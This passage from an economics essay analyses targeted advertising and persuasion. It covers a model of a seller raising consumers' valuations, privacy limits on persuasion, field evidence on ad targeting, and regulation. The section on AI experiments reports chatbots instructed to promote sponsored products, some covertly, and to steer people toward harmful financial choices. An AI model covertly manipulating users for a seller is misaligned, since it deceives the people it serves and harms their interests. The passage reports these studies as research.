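The seller's plan for perfect targeting is fragile because consumers whose valuations fall even slightly below the price do not buy. Suppose the seller knows all valuations, but each persuaded consumer's final valuation lands within a distance h of its target, with all values in that range equally likely. If the seller aims at 0.82 and charges 0.82, half of the persuaded consumers fall short and do not buy, however small h is. Sales drop from 82 to 50 percent of the market and revenue from 0.673 to 0.410. The seller has still spent 0.175 on advertising, so its net profit is 0.235, less than it would earn without advertising.

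The seller can fix the problem by cutting the price by h after the campaign, so that everyone it tried to persuade buys. This costs h per sale, or 0.82h in total. It can also keep the price and aim h higher. The extra advertising also costs about 0.82h, because the marginal costs again add up to the share who buy. With an error of up to 0.01, either remedy costs about 0.008, or 3 percent of the full gain from targeting.

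With an error of up to 0.05, the seller earns 0.457 if it aims high and adjusts its price and cutoff. It earns almost the same with ten groups, because persuaded consumers end up 0.05 above the price on average in both cases. As the error shrinks, profit approaches 0.498, so Dai and Koh's interpretation holds for the seller's profit.

In practice, errors may have no firm upper limit. If so, any margin the seller chooses will leave some people unwilling to pay the price, and the seller increases the margin only until the extra sales no longer cover the extra cost.

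### Misjudging what consumers would pay

Small mistakes about consumers' original valuations have much the same effect. If the seller thinks a consumer values the product at 0.52 when the true figure is 0.50, it raises their valuation by 0.02 too little. The seller can again secure the sale by adding a margin as large as the biggest likely mistake. It also has to advertise to people it believes are just above the price, since some of them are really below it, but the increases they need are small and cheap.

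A margin doesn't help with large mistakes. Suppose the seller's data on some consumers describe someone else, chosen at random. A person at 0.3 whom the seller mistakes for someone at 0.7 gets a lift of 0.12 and does not buy. Another at 0.9 may get a large lift although they would have bought anyway. If the seller keeps the perfect plan and a price of 0.82, only 38 percent of these consumers buy. The seller earns an average of 0.141 per misidentified consumer after advertising, compared with 0.498 per consumer it identifies correctly.

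Profit therefore falls by about 0.036 for every tenth of the market that the seller misidentifies, but the plan earns more than the best uniform campaign until the seller misidentifies about six in ten consumers. This assumes that consumers draw no conclusions from being targeted. If they do, as in the model by Ning and colleagues, the accuracy of the data also affects how much an ad can convince them.

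### Keeping the price low despite errors

The consumers' plan is more fragile because it leaves the seller indifferent between charging 0.266 and returning to 0.5, with a profit of 0.25 either way. Suppose the designer aims exactly at 0.266 and half of the persuaded consumers fall slightly short. The seller would then earn only 0.223 at that price. Cutting the price a little would bring these consumers back but still earn the seller less than 0.25, so it charges 0.5. Consumers lose the whole benefit of the low price, and their surplus after advertising cost is 0.119, slightly less than without advertising.

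If errors are at most 0.02, the designer can correct for them by aiming 0.02 higher. This costs only about 0.002 more, because few people need persuading and their lifts are small. To guard against misjudging the seller's alternatives, the designer can also guarantee the seller 2 percent more revenue than it could earn at a price of 0.5, which costs consumers about another 0.005. With both precautions, consumer surplus after advertising cost is still about 0.235, compared with 0.125 without advertising.

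But aiming higher creates a new danger. Under the perfect plan, all persuaded consumers are willing to pay exactly 0.266, so even a tiny price increase would drive them all away at once. With a margin of h, their valuations are spread between 0.266 and 0.266 + 2h, and a small increase loses only some of them. The seller keeps the low price if

1 − k ≤ p × [1 + (p − k)/(2h)].

The left side is the extra revenue, per unit of price increase, from everyone who buys. The right side is the revenue lost as buyers leave. The 1 in the brackets represents unpersuaded consumers with valuations just above the price, and the fraction represents the persuaded ones. With a price p of 0.266 and a cutoff k of 0.061, the condition holds as long as h is at most about 0.04.

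If errors are twice as large and the designer keeps the same target price and cutoff, the seller charges 0.339. Almost half of the persuaded consumers then don't buy, although the designer has paid to advertise to them. Unpersuaded consumers with values between 0.266 and 0.339 don't buy either. Consumer surplus after advertising cost is 0.184, which is still better than with no advertising, and a designer who anticipated the seller's response could improve on it.

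Coarse groups also tempt the seller to raise its price, because they leave some people willing to pay well above it. Suppose the designer splits the persuaded range from 0.061 to 0.266 into equal groups and raises the lowest valuation in each to 0.266. With two groups, the seller earns most by charging 0.290. With three, it keeps the price at 0.266, and consumers get 0.239 after advertising cost, or 97 percent of the gain under perfect targeting. A profit-seeking seller that used three groups within its own persuaded range would get only 74 percent of its full gain. The consumers' plan can use cruder data because it persuades fewer people and raises their valuations less, but it depends more on predicting how the seller will set its price.

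### Targeting people who are easy to persuade

A designer may also know how easy each consumer is to persuade. Dai and Koh extend their model by giving each consumer a susceptibility as well as a valuation. Raising a more susceptible person's valuation by a given amount never costs more than doing the same for a less susceptible person who starts with the same valuation. Their Theorem 1B covers designers who maximize a weighted sum of ex-ante consumer surplus and producer surplus, minus advertising cost.

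The seller's best plan keeps its usual form, but the valuation cutoff is lower for consumers who are easier to persuade. Two consumers with the same valuation bring the seller the same revenue and lose the same amount when they buy, so they differ only in how much the advertising costs. If the more expensive one is worth persuading, so is the other.

Suppose the cost factor in the running example is 1 for half of consumers and 3 for the other half, regardless of their valuations. A seller that uses the same cutoff for everyone faces an average factor of 2, so it charges 0.82 and earns 0.498 as before. A seller that can tell the two groups apart charges 0.882 and earns 0.538. It persuades all the consumers with a factor of 1 who initially value the product below the price, including those who value it at zero, but persuades those with a factor of 3 only if their initial valuation is above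 0.34. Ex-ante consumer surplus falls from −0.189 to −0.261.

Dai and Koh cite studies in which advertising had more influence on older people and on new or infrequent users. When a designer uses such differences to lower the price for consumers as a whole, susceptible people who place a low value on the product are the first to buy it at a loss. The price is lower partly because some people are easier to manipulate, so the plan is harder to defend than one in which the people who lose differ from other consumers only in how much they want the product.

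Not knowing who is susceptible also makes persuasion less precise. If the seller spends the amount an average consumer would require on each person, the susceptible half rise 41 percent further than intended and the resistant half fall 18 percent short. This error, unlike a fixed one, is largest for people who need the biggest lift. The seller can avoid missed sales by treating everyone as resistant, but then its best net profit is 0.438, 0.1 less than if it could tell the types apart.

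### When messages may reveal only so much

A seller that persuades by revealing information may have to limit how precise that information is to protect people's privacy. *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of limit. In its main example, a platform tries to persuade an advertiser to buy the chance to show an ad to a particular user. The platform knows whether the user belongs to the advertiser's target group, and wants to reveal enough to make the sale without exposing the user's data.

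Differential privacy limits how much a message can depend on one person's data. Under the strict version, no message may be more than e^ε times as likely when the user is in the target group as when they are not, or vice versa. An advertiser that updates its beliefs correctly can therefore raise or lower its odds that the user is in the group by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is zero, the advertiser learns nothing from the message, and if ε is 0.1, the odds can change by up to about 10 percent.

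Suppose the advertiser initially thinks there is a 47.5 percent chance that the user is in the target group, and buys if it believes the chance is at least 50 percent. Without a privacy rule, the platform can make the sale 95 percent of the time. Under a privacy rule with ε = 0.1, it can never make the sale, because the advertiser's belief can rise only to just below 50 percent.

A looser version of the rule allows a small extra probability, δ, beyond the strict limit. With ε = 0.095 and δ = 0.01, the platform can make the sale 54 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues prove that the two versions differ in this way under a wide range of privacy limits, but for initial beliefs chosen to make the difference large. In the example, the strict rule only just holds the advertiser back, so a tiny relaxation has a large effect. Raising ε slightly above 0.1 would also bring the chance of a sale to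 about 50 percent.

The earlier market of keen consumers and sceptics shows what happens as the limit is relaxed further. The product suits 30 percent of consumers, keen ones buy at a belief of 0.4 and sceptics at 0.6. Suppose outsiders may see the messages, so the rule limits what each one reveals about whether the product suits its recipient. The seller still knows who is keen. Applying Pan and colleagues' limit on beliefs gives these results:

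| Privacy limit (ε) | Keen consumers who buy | Sceptics who buy | Total sales, tailored signals | Total sales, best common signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 71% | 45% | 58% | 45% |
| 3 | 74% | 48% | 61% | 48% |
| No limit | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

Keen consumers abruptly become persuadable at about ε = 0.44, and sceptics at about ε = 1.25. Beyond those points, sales rise smoothly towards the level they would reach without a privacy limit. At ε = 1, tailoring adds nothing, because the seller can persuade only keen consumers and a common signal persuades them equally well. At ε = 2, tailoring is worth as much as it would be without any privacy rule. The rule limits what messages reveal about fit, but the seller can still use its knowledge of how much convincing each consumer needs. To prevent that, the rule would also have to protect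 information about whether a consumer is keen. Pan and colleagues allow for rules that protect some facts about a person and not others.

They also prove that for any ε up to 1, there is an initial belief at which strict privacy lowers the platform's chance of a sale by at least 37 percentage points. This guaranteed loss shrinks towards zero as ε grows. The only consumers the platform then cannot persuade are very pessimistic, and it could make few sales to them even without the rule. For any given initial belief above zero, a loose enough limit has almost no effect.

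*Inferentially-Private Private Information* (2024) studies a related limit on how much a released signal lets others infer about a secret. For some decisions, moving from perfect privacy to any leakage at all can make the signal arbitrarily more valuable. A sender can also protect privacy by using fewer, coarser messages, but *On the Interplay of Privacy, Persuasion and Quantization* (2025) notes that this may make persuasion less effective.

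Differential privacy restricts information about individuals much more than information about large groups. In Pan and colleagues' general model, changing one person's data can change the probability of a message by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor applies again for each additional person whose data changes, so a message may depend strongly on whether 300 or 500 people in a database have some trait. Pan and colleagues prove that when all users are interchangeable in the parties' beliefs and payoffs, the platform loses nothing by basing its signals only on how many users have the trait. A strict privacy rule can therefore rule out persuasion based on one person's data while still letting a seller persuade with statistics about the whole market.

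## What experiments and market data show

In the running example, a seller that targets precisely charges 0.82 because it can persuade chosen consumers cheaply and because everyone then faces the same price. Experiments with AI-written messages and field data from advertising platforms bear on both conditions. Few of these studies compare a tailored campaign with an equally good general one, so it is often hard to separate the effect of tailoring from that of persuasion itself.

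### AI persuasion with and without tailoring

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. They also randomly assigned each participant to a search page or to one of four chatbot versions, which ran on five leading models of the time.

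| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, all described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

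Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points. The warning and labels reduced that increase by only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

Tailoring was one of the chatbot's tactics. Personal appeals appeared 65 percentage points more often in its descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, and conversations that relied more on them were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. But this may not mean that tailoring persuaded readers, because the chatbot chose its own tactics, and a reader who says a lot about their tastes may be both easier to tailor to and easier to persuade. Raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly, which require no knowledge of the reader, were more strongly associated with success.

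The experiment may also understate what targeting can do. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, the chatbot often had to promote books that did not suit the reader, whereas a real advertiser could choose which readers to approach.

The results on willingness to pay fit Dai and Koh's model less well. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. The chatbot changed which book people chose without detectably raising the share who preferred their choice to a dollar. It may have raised their opinion of the sponsored book to the level of the one they would otherwise have picked, or it may have lowered their opinion of the alternatives. In a model with one product, both count as a higher valuation. The ex-post measure is hard to defend in the second case, because criticizing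 other books doesn't make the sponsored one more enjoyable.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested personal and general appeals in separate studies. In the first, 400 people saw ads that a language model and human writers had tailored to a personality trait, either openness or neuroticism. Participants preferred the model's version 51.1 percent of the time, a statistical tie. In the second, 800 people saw ads built on general appeals such as authority, consensus and scarcity, and preferred the model's version 59.1 percent of the time.

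AI's advantage over human writers was thus larger without personalization. Neither study directly compared general ads with tailored ones, so this does not show that general ads persuade better. The second study also added images to the text. The percentages measure which ad people preferred, not what they bought.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions to discuss with a chatbot. Some of the financial decisions involved products that were excessive, did not exist or created dependence. When the chatbot secretly favoured a harmful option, people switched to a harmful one in about 60 percent of financial cases. With a neutral chatbot, the figure was 28 percent in the paper's results section and 36 percent in its abstract. Adding established psychological tactics did not increase harmful switches.

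The neutral chatbot also moved people to the best option in 32 percent of financial cases, compared with about 5 percent for the manipulative ones. Part of the harm from a seller's assistant is therefore the loss of good advice an impartial one would have given. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial switches, which fits Dai and Koh's assumption that consumers differ in susceptibility. But no version of the chatbot targeted these people specifically, so the experiment cannot show what a seller would gain from targeting them.

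An older book-buying experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), found that steering worked even on participants who correctly guessed which book the chatbot favoured. This too is evidence about AI persuasion in general, not tailoring.

Most direct comparisons of tailored and general AI messages concern politics and public causes, and their results differ. In 2024, Matz and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charitable giving. Personalized ChatGPT messages had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). But Meguellati and colleagues review political experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring added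 little on average. The quality of the general message may explain part of the disagreement, since tailoring has more room to improve on a weak message.

In another experiment, GPT-4 received demographic information about its debate opponent and was more persuasive than a human debater about two thirds of the time. Because this result compares an informed AI with a person, it does not by itself show how much the information helped.

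A later political study, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues, examined what makes a model persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites it as evidence that further training and prompting are important, and a seller can use both without knowing anything about the recipient. There is still little evidence on personalization itself. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used it.

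In Dai and Koh's model, the seller gains by choosing whom to persuade and how far, not by using more persuasive messages, so weak results for tailored messages would not refute it. The experiments are more relevant to the size of that gain, which becomes small relative to the profit from uniform persuasion if AI makes good general messages very cheap.

### Choosing who sees the ad

The best field evidence on choosing an audience comes from a change Apple made in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook and other platforms lost much of the data they used to find likely buyers.

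*Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compares two kinds of Facebook ad from the same advertisers. Ads meant to produce purchases depend heavily on the data Facebook lost through Apple's change, while ads meant to produce clicks depend on it less. After the change, the click-through rate of the purchase ads fell by 37.1 percent relative to that of the click ads, which shows that the data had helped Facebook find interested people.

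Targeting can find interested people without persuading them, because some would have bought without the ad. *Regulating Behavioral Ads*, a 2026 review of the economic evidence, describes a randomized field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang in which ads worked best on consumers who were already likely to buy. The ad platform contributed 4.35 percent of the profit but charged the merchant about 8.12 percent of it.

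This pattern roughly fits Dai and Koh's Theorem 1, since people who value the product at just under its price would look like likely buyers in purchase data. But people who already value it above the price would look like likely buyers too, and the seller in the theorem spends nothing on them. A platform that predicts purchases without measuring what the ad changes cannot tell the two groups apart, and it has little reason to try if it earns money whenever a targeted person buys.

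More personal data can also make an ad less effective, whereas in the model, knowing more about a consumer never hurts the seller. The same review cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of ads shown to people who had already looked at a product. Ads picturing the specific products people had viewed did worse than general brand ads, although they did better with some consumers, such as those whose preferences had changed. According to other work in the review, effectiveness depends on how intrusive people find an ad and how much control they feel they have over their data.

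### What buyers get from targeted ads

Clicks and sales are weak evidence of whether buyers gain. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) compared products in targeted ads with what the same people could have found elsewhere. They asked 487 people to collect ads while browsing, which yielded 1,169 usable products. For each product, they found a competing one through an ordinary web search and drew a random one from another participant's ads. Participants then rated all three kinds of product.

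The sellers in the ads were smaller, less familiar and of somewhat lower quality than the sellers from the search. More of them had the lowest grade from the Better Business Bureau, which rates American companies, and their average customer rating was 3.41 stars, compared with 3.53. The competing products from the search were also about 10 percent cheaper.

That price gap could reflect differences between the products, so the researchers also looked at 609 items that several sellers offered in identical form. For these, the price in the ad was 7.75 percent below the average price in the search results but 7.9 percent above the lowest. On average, someone who buys from the ad therefore pays less than someone who picks a search result at random, but more than someone who compares prices.

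Participants found the advertised products more relevant than the random ones, but about as relevant as those from the search. Knowing which type of product interests a person may therefore be enough to get most of the benefit of targeting. In a follow-up with 490 people, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) found that the advertised products' advantage over random ones disappeared once they accounted for what participants had recently searched for. They estimated that consumers were better off with the search results than with the targeted ads.

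These comparisons do not show that targeting causes high prices or poor quality. Small sellers that rank low in search results have more reason to buy targeted ads, and they might charge more even without targeting. In the first study, 385 of the 487 participants used ad blockers, opt-outs or other privacy tools, which may have made the targeting less accurate. Both studies covered only display ads on websites, so their results may not apply to social media.

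Buyers' regret is closer to what the ex-ante measure captures. *Regulating Behavioral Ads* summarizes a field experiment by Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti in which people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases, while people who removed one became less satisfied with their recent purchases. This suggests that ads cause some purchases that people later consider mistakes. But an ad blocker removes both general and targeted ads, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The review also cites evidence that fraud complaints fell substantially after Apple's change. The models leave out this benefit of less tracking because in them, every seller delivers the product it promised.

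Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no measurable harm in their experiment on Facebook users, but they tested only whether ads changed how much people valued Facebook. They offered users in 13 countries between 5 and 100 dollars to deactivate their accounts for a month, and estimated the amount at which half would accept. That amount was $31.95 for people who had never had ads in their news feeds and $31.04 for people who had. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $3.18 a month, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

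People's answers to such an offer mainly reflect how pleasant and useful they find Facebook, with or without ads. In a presentation of the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a full accounting would have to include consumers who click on an ad and buy the product. In the running example, all the harm to consumers comes from what they buy and the price they pay.

### How prices respond to targeting

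Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, used Apple's change to study prices directly. Before the change, 65 percent of clothing retailers' advertising on Meta's platforms went to people who later refused tracking, compared with 31 percent for telephone services. The researchers compared the tenth of industries with the highest shares to the tenth with the lowest, using Meta's records of 1.4 million American advertisers and official data on firms and prices.

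In the most exposed industries, advertising spending on Meta fell by about 28 percent relative to the least exposed, the number of business establishments fell by 1 percent, and prices rose by 2.9 percent. In Dai and Koh's model, by contrast, a single seller that lost the ability to target would cut its price from 0.82 to 0.57.

The results are compatible because they involve different mechanisms. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the higher prices to weaker competition. When small firms can no longer find customers cheaply, some leave the market and the rest charge more. This mechanism doesn't apply to Dai and Koh's seller, which is a monopolist. Targeting may still have led some sellers to charge more before 2021, but in these industries the effect of extra competition seems to have been stronger.

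The 2.9 percent figure depends on the assumption that prices in the two groups of industries would have moved in parallel without Apple's change. This is a strong assumption because pandemic shortages during the period affected clothing and sports equipment very differently from telephone services. Deisenroth works for Meta, which lost data because of the change. The researchers make no claim about whether society gained or lost overall.

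Dai and Koh also assume that each seller charges everyone the same price. Earlier checks of online shops support this assumption. Where prices differed between shoppers, the median difference was below 1.6 percent. Amazon has also publicly committed not to use personalized prices. The checks predate AI shopping assistants, so they are weak evidence about prices in 2026.

Consumers can also pay different prices for the same item when no seller discriminates. The 609 identical items in the study by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues had several prices because several sellers offered them. A platform that knows who rarely compares prices could show those people ads from expensive sellers and show careful shoppers ads from cheap ones. Each seller would still post a single price, so checking any one shop for personalized pricing would not reveal the difference.

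### Advertising in AI assistants

AI assistants became a large advertising market during 2026. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of a billion dollars, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then, ads were available in 89 countries and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The revenue is still small for an audience of this size, at less than a dollar a year per weekly user.

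An advertiser can learn more about what someone wants from a conversation than from a single search. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets the user's intentions over several turns, and an auction then determines which sponsored placements appear. This method targets users by current need and does not require an estimate of what they would pay, although a user who mentions a budget or a deadline provides one.

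These sponsored placements resemble the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which listed sponsored books first with little effect. The large effect came from a chatbot that argued for the sponsored books. How much ads in assistants change what people buy may therefore depend less on how accurately the system selects the ads than on whether the assistant's own answers stay neutral.

### Costs and prices still to measure

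None of these studies estimates the cost of raising a given consumer's valuation by a given amount, which is the estimate most needed for Dai and Koh's model. The book experiment comes closest, but it did not vary the amount of persuasion in measured steps, and its main outcome was a choice between books. To estimate the cost, researchers would have to measure what people would pay before any advertising, randomly vary how much persuasion each person receives, and then measure again. They would need people with many different starting valuations, because the cost in the model depends on the starting valuation.

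This cost strongly affects the price a targeting seller charges, which in the running example is 0.82 when the cost factor is 2 and 0.54 when it is 100. Without an estimate of the cost, the model predicts which way targeting moves a monopolist's price but not whether anyone would notice the change. Advertising platforms are in the best position to estimate it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced new tools to help businesses measure the impact of their ads. Such tools could help estimate the cost if they compared people who saw an ad with similar people who did not, and if prices varied enough to reveal what each group would pay.

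How posted prices respond to targeting is harder to measure, because an experiment like the one on Facebook leaves them unchanged. A platform would have to vary targeting precision across whole markets, for example by region, and record what sellers then charged. Markets with one dominant seller would be the most informative, because rivals entering and leaving would not obscure the result.

An easier test would be for a seller to vary its price slightly after a targeted campaign, which could show how closely its advertising resembled the plan in the theory. In the running example, a 1 percent price increase would lose the seller about 1 percent of its buyers after the best uniform campaign, but 79 percent, including every persuaded consumer, after a perfectly targeted one. If persuasion could overshoot or undershoot by up to 0.05 and the seller adjusted its plan accordingly, the loss would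 be about 7 percent.

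## What regulation of targeting and persuasion can achieve

In the running example, a seller that can target freely leaves consumers with an ex-ante surplus of −0.189. Without any advertising they would have 0.125, and a designer working for them could raise that to about 0.24. Regulators rarely run advertising campaigns, but they can decide which campaigns a seller may run. The seller still pays for the advertising and sets the price, so the effect on consumers depends on how it responds to the rules.

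### Groups and limits

Dai and Koh describe a rule in two parts. The first part sorts consumers into groups by their original valuation, and the seller has to raise everyone's valuation in a group by the same amount. The second part sets the largest increase the seller may make in each group. The seller can always advertise less than the rule allows.

Several familiar policies are special cases. Without regulation, every consumer is a separate group and there are no limits. A ban on targeting puts everyone into one group, which leaves only uniform persuasion. A simple cap lets the seller tell all consumers apart but sets the same maximum increase for each. A tax changes the seller's costs instead of its options, but Dai and Koh state that suitable groups and limits can reproduce any plan the seller would choose under a proportional advertising tax.

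| Policy | Price | Seller's net profit | Ex-ante consumer surplus | Gains from trade, after advertising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.820 | 0.498 | −0.189 | 0.309 |
| Tax that triples the cost of advertising | 0.667 | 0.370 | 0 | 0.420 |
| Ban on targeting | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.082 | 0.367 |
| Cap of 0.1 on every increase | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.096 | 0.398 |
| No advertising at all | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
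| Best rule for consumers | 0.274 | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.492 |

The gains from trade under the tax include 0.049 of government revenue, which is a transfer and not a cost to society.

### Why taxes and bans stop at 0.125

The tax, the ban on targeting and the cap all work by reducing the seller's reach, which is the gap between the price and the lowest original valuation among its buyers. With a reach of r, the price in this example is (1 + r)/2 and ex-ante consumer surplus is (1 − 3r)(1 + r)/8. Without any of these policies, r is 0.64. A stricter policy brings r closer to zero, where consumer surplus is 0.125, but the seller uses any remaining reach to charge more. No tax rate would bring consumers up to 0.125, even if the government gave them all the tax revenue.

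A tax can still be a better tool than a ban on targeting. If a tax multiplied the cost of advertising by 14, a targeting seller would reduce its reach to 1/7, the same as in a uniform campaign. Consumers would face the same price and get the same surplus of 0.082 under either policy. But a targeted campaign needs much less advertising for the same reach, so the seller would earn 0.299 under the tax instead of 0.286 under the ban, and the government would collect 0.025.

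The tax would have to be large to have much effect. One that raised the cost by 10 percent would lower the price only from 0.82 to 0.80 and leave consumer surplus at −0.163. A tax that tripled the cost would raise the gains from trade from 0.309 to 0.420, almost the most that any such tax can achieve here, but consumers as a group would get no net benefit from the market.

Dai and Koh conclude that bans and taxes cannot improve on the no-advertising level, but this conclusion depends on the shape of demand. In the earlier market, where 30 percent of consumers value the product at 1 and the rest at 0.25, the seller charges 1 without advertising, and consumers gain nothing. If the seller can target and a tax multiplies its advertising cost by 2.5, then under the running example's cost function the seller does best by charging everyone 0.39 and persuading the whole lower group to buy. The higher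 group gains 0.18 in total and the lower group loses 0.10, so consumers as a whole are better off than without advertising. With a much higher tax, the seller goes back to serving only the higher group.

The case for a tax is different when advertising also informs people. Paul Romer proposed a tax on digital advertising in 2021. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a proportional tax on digital advertising revenue can raise consumer welfare in their model of ad-funded platforms. Because ads in that model also carry useful information, the best feasible policy keeps some advertising. This policy requires taxes and subsidies that vary with the amount of advertising, because the government has to let users sort themselves between plans.

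*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that, on platforms built on language models, slightly tightening a cap on advertising can raise or lower consumer surplus. In some cases, the best cap allows some advertising but still limits it.

### The best rule for consumers

To do better than 0.125, a rule must make persuasion useful to the seller only at a low price. Dai and Koh's Proposition 6 describes the best rule of this kind. The seller may advertise only to consumers whose original valuations lie between a cutoff k and a price p, and may raise those valuations no higher than p.

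To find k and p, Dai and Koh first set aside the details of the rule and look for the advertising plan that benefits consumers most, provided that the seller will charge the intended price and earn at least as much as it would without advertising. The best plan has the familiar form in which the seller raises the willingness to pay of everyone just below the price to exactly that price. They then build the rule around this plan.

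In the running example, the seller must keep 0.25 after paying for the advertising:

p(1 − k) − (2/3)(p − k)³ = 0.25.

The first term is revenue and the second is the advertising cost. Consumers get the gains from trade minus what they pay, or (1 − k²)/2 − p(1 − k). Maximizing this subject to the seller's condition gives

k(1 − k) = 2(p − k)²(1 − p).

The two equations give a cutoff of 0.067 and a price of 0.274. Consumer surplus is 0.242, almost the same as under the consumers' plan after subtracting its advertising cost. The price is slightly higher than the 0.266 under that plan because the seller now pays for the advertising and has to recover the cost from buyers.

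### Why the seller obeys

If the seller charges more than 0.274, advertising is useless to it, because the seller is not allowed to raise anyone's valuation that far. Its best price is then 0.5, which earns 0.25.

At a price of 0.274, persuading a consumer costs at most 0.086, so the seller persuades as much as it is permitted to. It sells to 93 percent of the market, takes in 0.256 and spends 0.006 on advertising, so its profit is again 0.25. A lower price would reduce the revenue from all these buyers and save very little on advertising.

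Dai and Koh give a more general argument that the seller would not prefer a lower price. At any price below the limit, the seller could persuade only people whom the rule already lets it persuade. Consumers would pay less, and no additional consumer would buy at a loss. If the seller also preferred such a plan, both sides would be better off, and the regulator would have built the rule around it instead.

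The seller is therefore indifferent between following the plan and ignoring the permission, and a regulator could make it prefer the plan by leaving it slightly more profit. Once the seller has paid for the campaign, it strictly prefers to keep the price low, because a price of 0.274 brings in 0.256 and a price of 0.5 brings in only 0.25.

### What the regulator has to know

Dai and Koh present the rule as a benchmark and accept that a real regulator would have limited information and face political pressure. To calculate 0.067 and 0.274, the regulator would need to know the whole demand curve and the cost of persuasion. To enforce the rule, it would also have to check what individual consumers were willing to pay before and after seeing an ad.

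Some regulatory mistakes are harmless. If persuasion costs more than the regulator believed, the seller doesn't use it, charges 0.5 and leaves consumers with 0.125. Permitting too much persuasion is more dangerous. If the seller could raise every valuation below 0.4 to that level, it would charge 0.4 and sell to the whole market, and consumers would get only 0.1.

In this example, the regulator could achieve nearly as much with a simpler rule that allows targeted advertising only for products priced at or below a ceiling and bans all other advertising. With a ceiling of 0.262, the seller would persuade everyone who values the product at less than that and still earn 0.25, and consumers would get 0.238. The regulator would not have to observe any individual's valuation. Any ceiling between 0.262 and 0.375 would be better for consumers than no advertising. At 0.3, consumers would get 0.2, and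 the seller would still accept the offer if persuasion cost three times as much as expected.

A regulator that can enforce a price ceiling could also impose one and ban all advertising. A maximum price of 0.274 would give consumers 0.263, more than Dai and Koh's best rule, and nobody would buy at a loss. But it would cut the seller's profit from 0.25 to 0.199. The advertising rule is therefore useful mainly where the seller needs that profit to stay in the market, for instance to cover fixed costs that the example leaves out. Otherwise, a price ceiling without advertising is simpler and better for consumers.

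A regulator could also stop some consumers from seeing the product at all. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) shows that this can lower the price, because a seller that loses some of its keenest customers has less reason to charge a high price. When valuations are evenly spread, as in the running example, the best exclusion policy raises consumer surplus from 0.125 to about 0.134. However, the excluded consumers can no longer buy the product, and the gain is less than a tenth of what the best advertising rule offers.

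The regulator may also know less than the seller about the seller's costs. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) studies how to regulate a monopolist that knows its customers' valuations and, without regulation, would charge each of them a personal price. If the regulator can use taxes, the best way to regulate the seller's use of consumer data depends on how severe adverse selection is, meaning how far the customers who value the product most are also the most expensive to serve. Dai and Koh's regulator, by contrast, has all the relevant information.

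### A permission to persuade people against their interests

The best rule is awkward as a consumer protection law because it permits advertising only to the 21 percent who will lose from buying. They lose 0.022 in total, and the worst-off among them pays 0.207 more than the product was worth to them. The rule also forbids advertising to people who value the product at more than 0.274, although an ad would do them no harm at that price.

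The simpler price ceiling has the same problem on a larger scale, because the seller persuades 26 percent of the market and these buyers lose 0.034. In both cases the other buyers gain far more than the persuaded buyers lose. But a regulator would have to tell the persuaded buyers that it had approved the campaign that misled them, which is hard to reconcile with the usual purpose of such laws. A ban on all advertising avoids this objection but gives up about half of the possible consumer surplus.

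### What existing laws restrict

Laws and proposals generally limit how sellers tell people apart, how they influence them, or what data they collect. The table shows a selection as of late 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Telling people apart | Moving them | Collecting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | No | Yes, if it causes significant harm | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Yes, for minors and sensitive traits | Yes, through a ban on manipulative interfaces | No |
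| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Addresses personalized pricing | Yes, through bans on manipulative design | Not its main aim |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | In force | Yes, for minors | No | Yes |
| California privacy law | In force | Partly | No | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | Enacted | No | Yes, for chatbots and minors | No |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Introduced in 2024, not passed | Partly | No | Yes |
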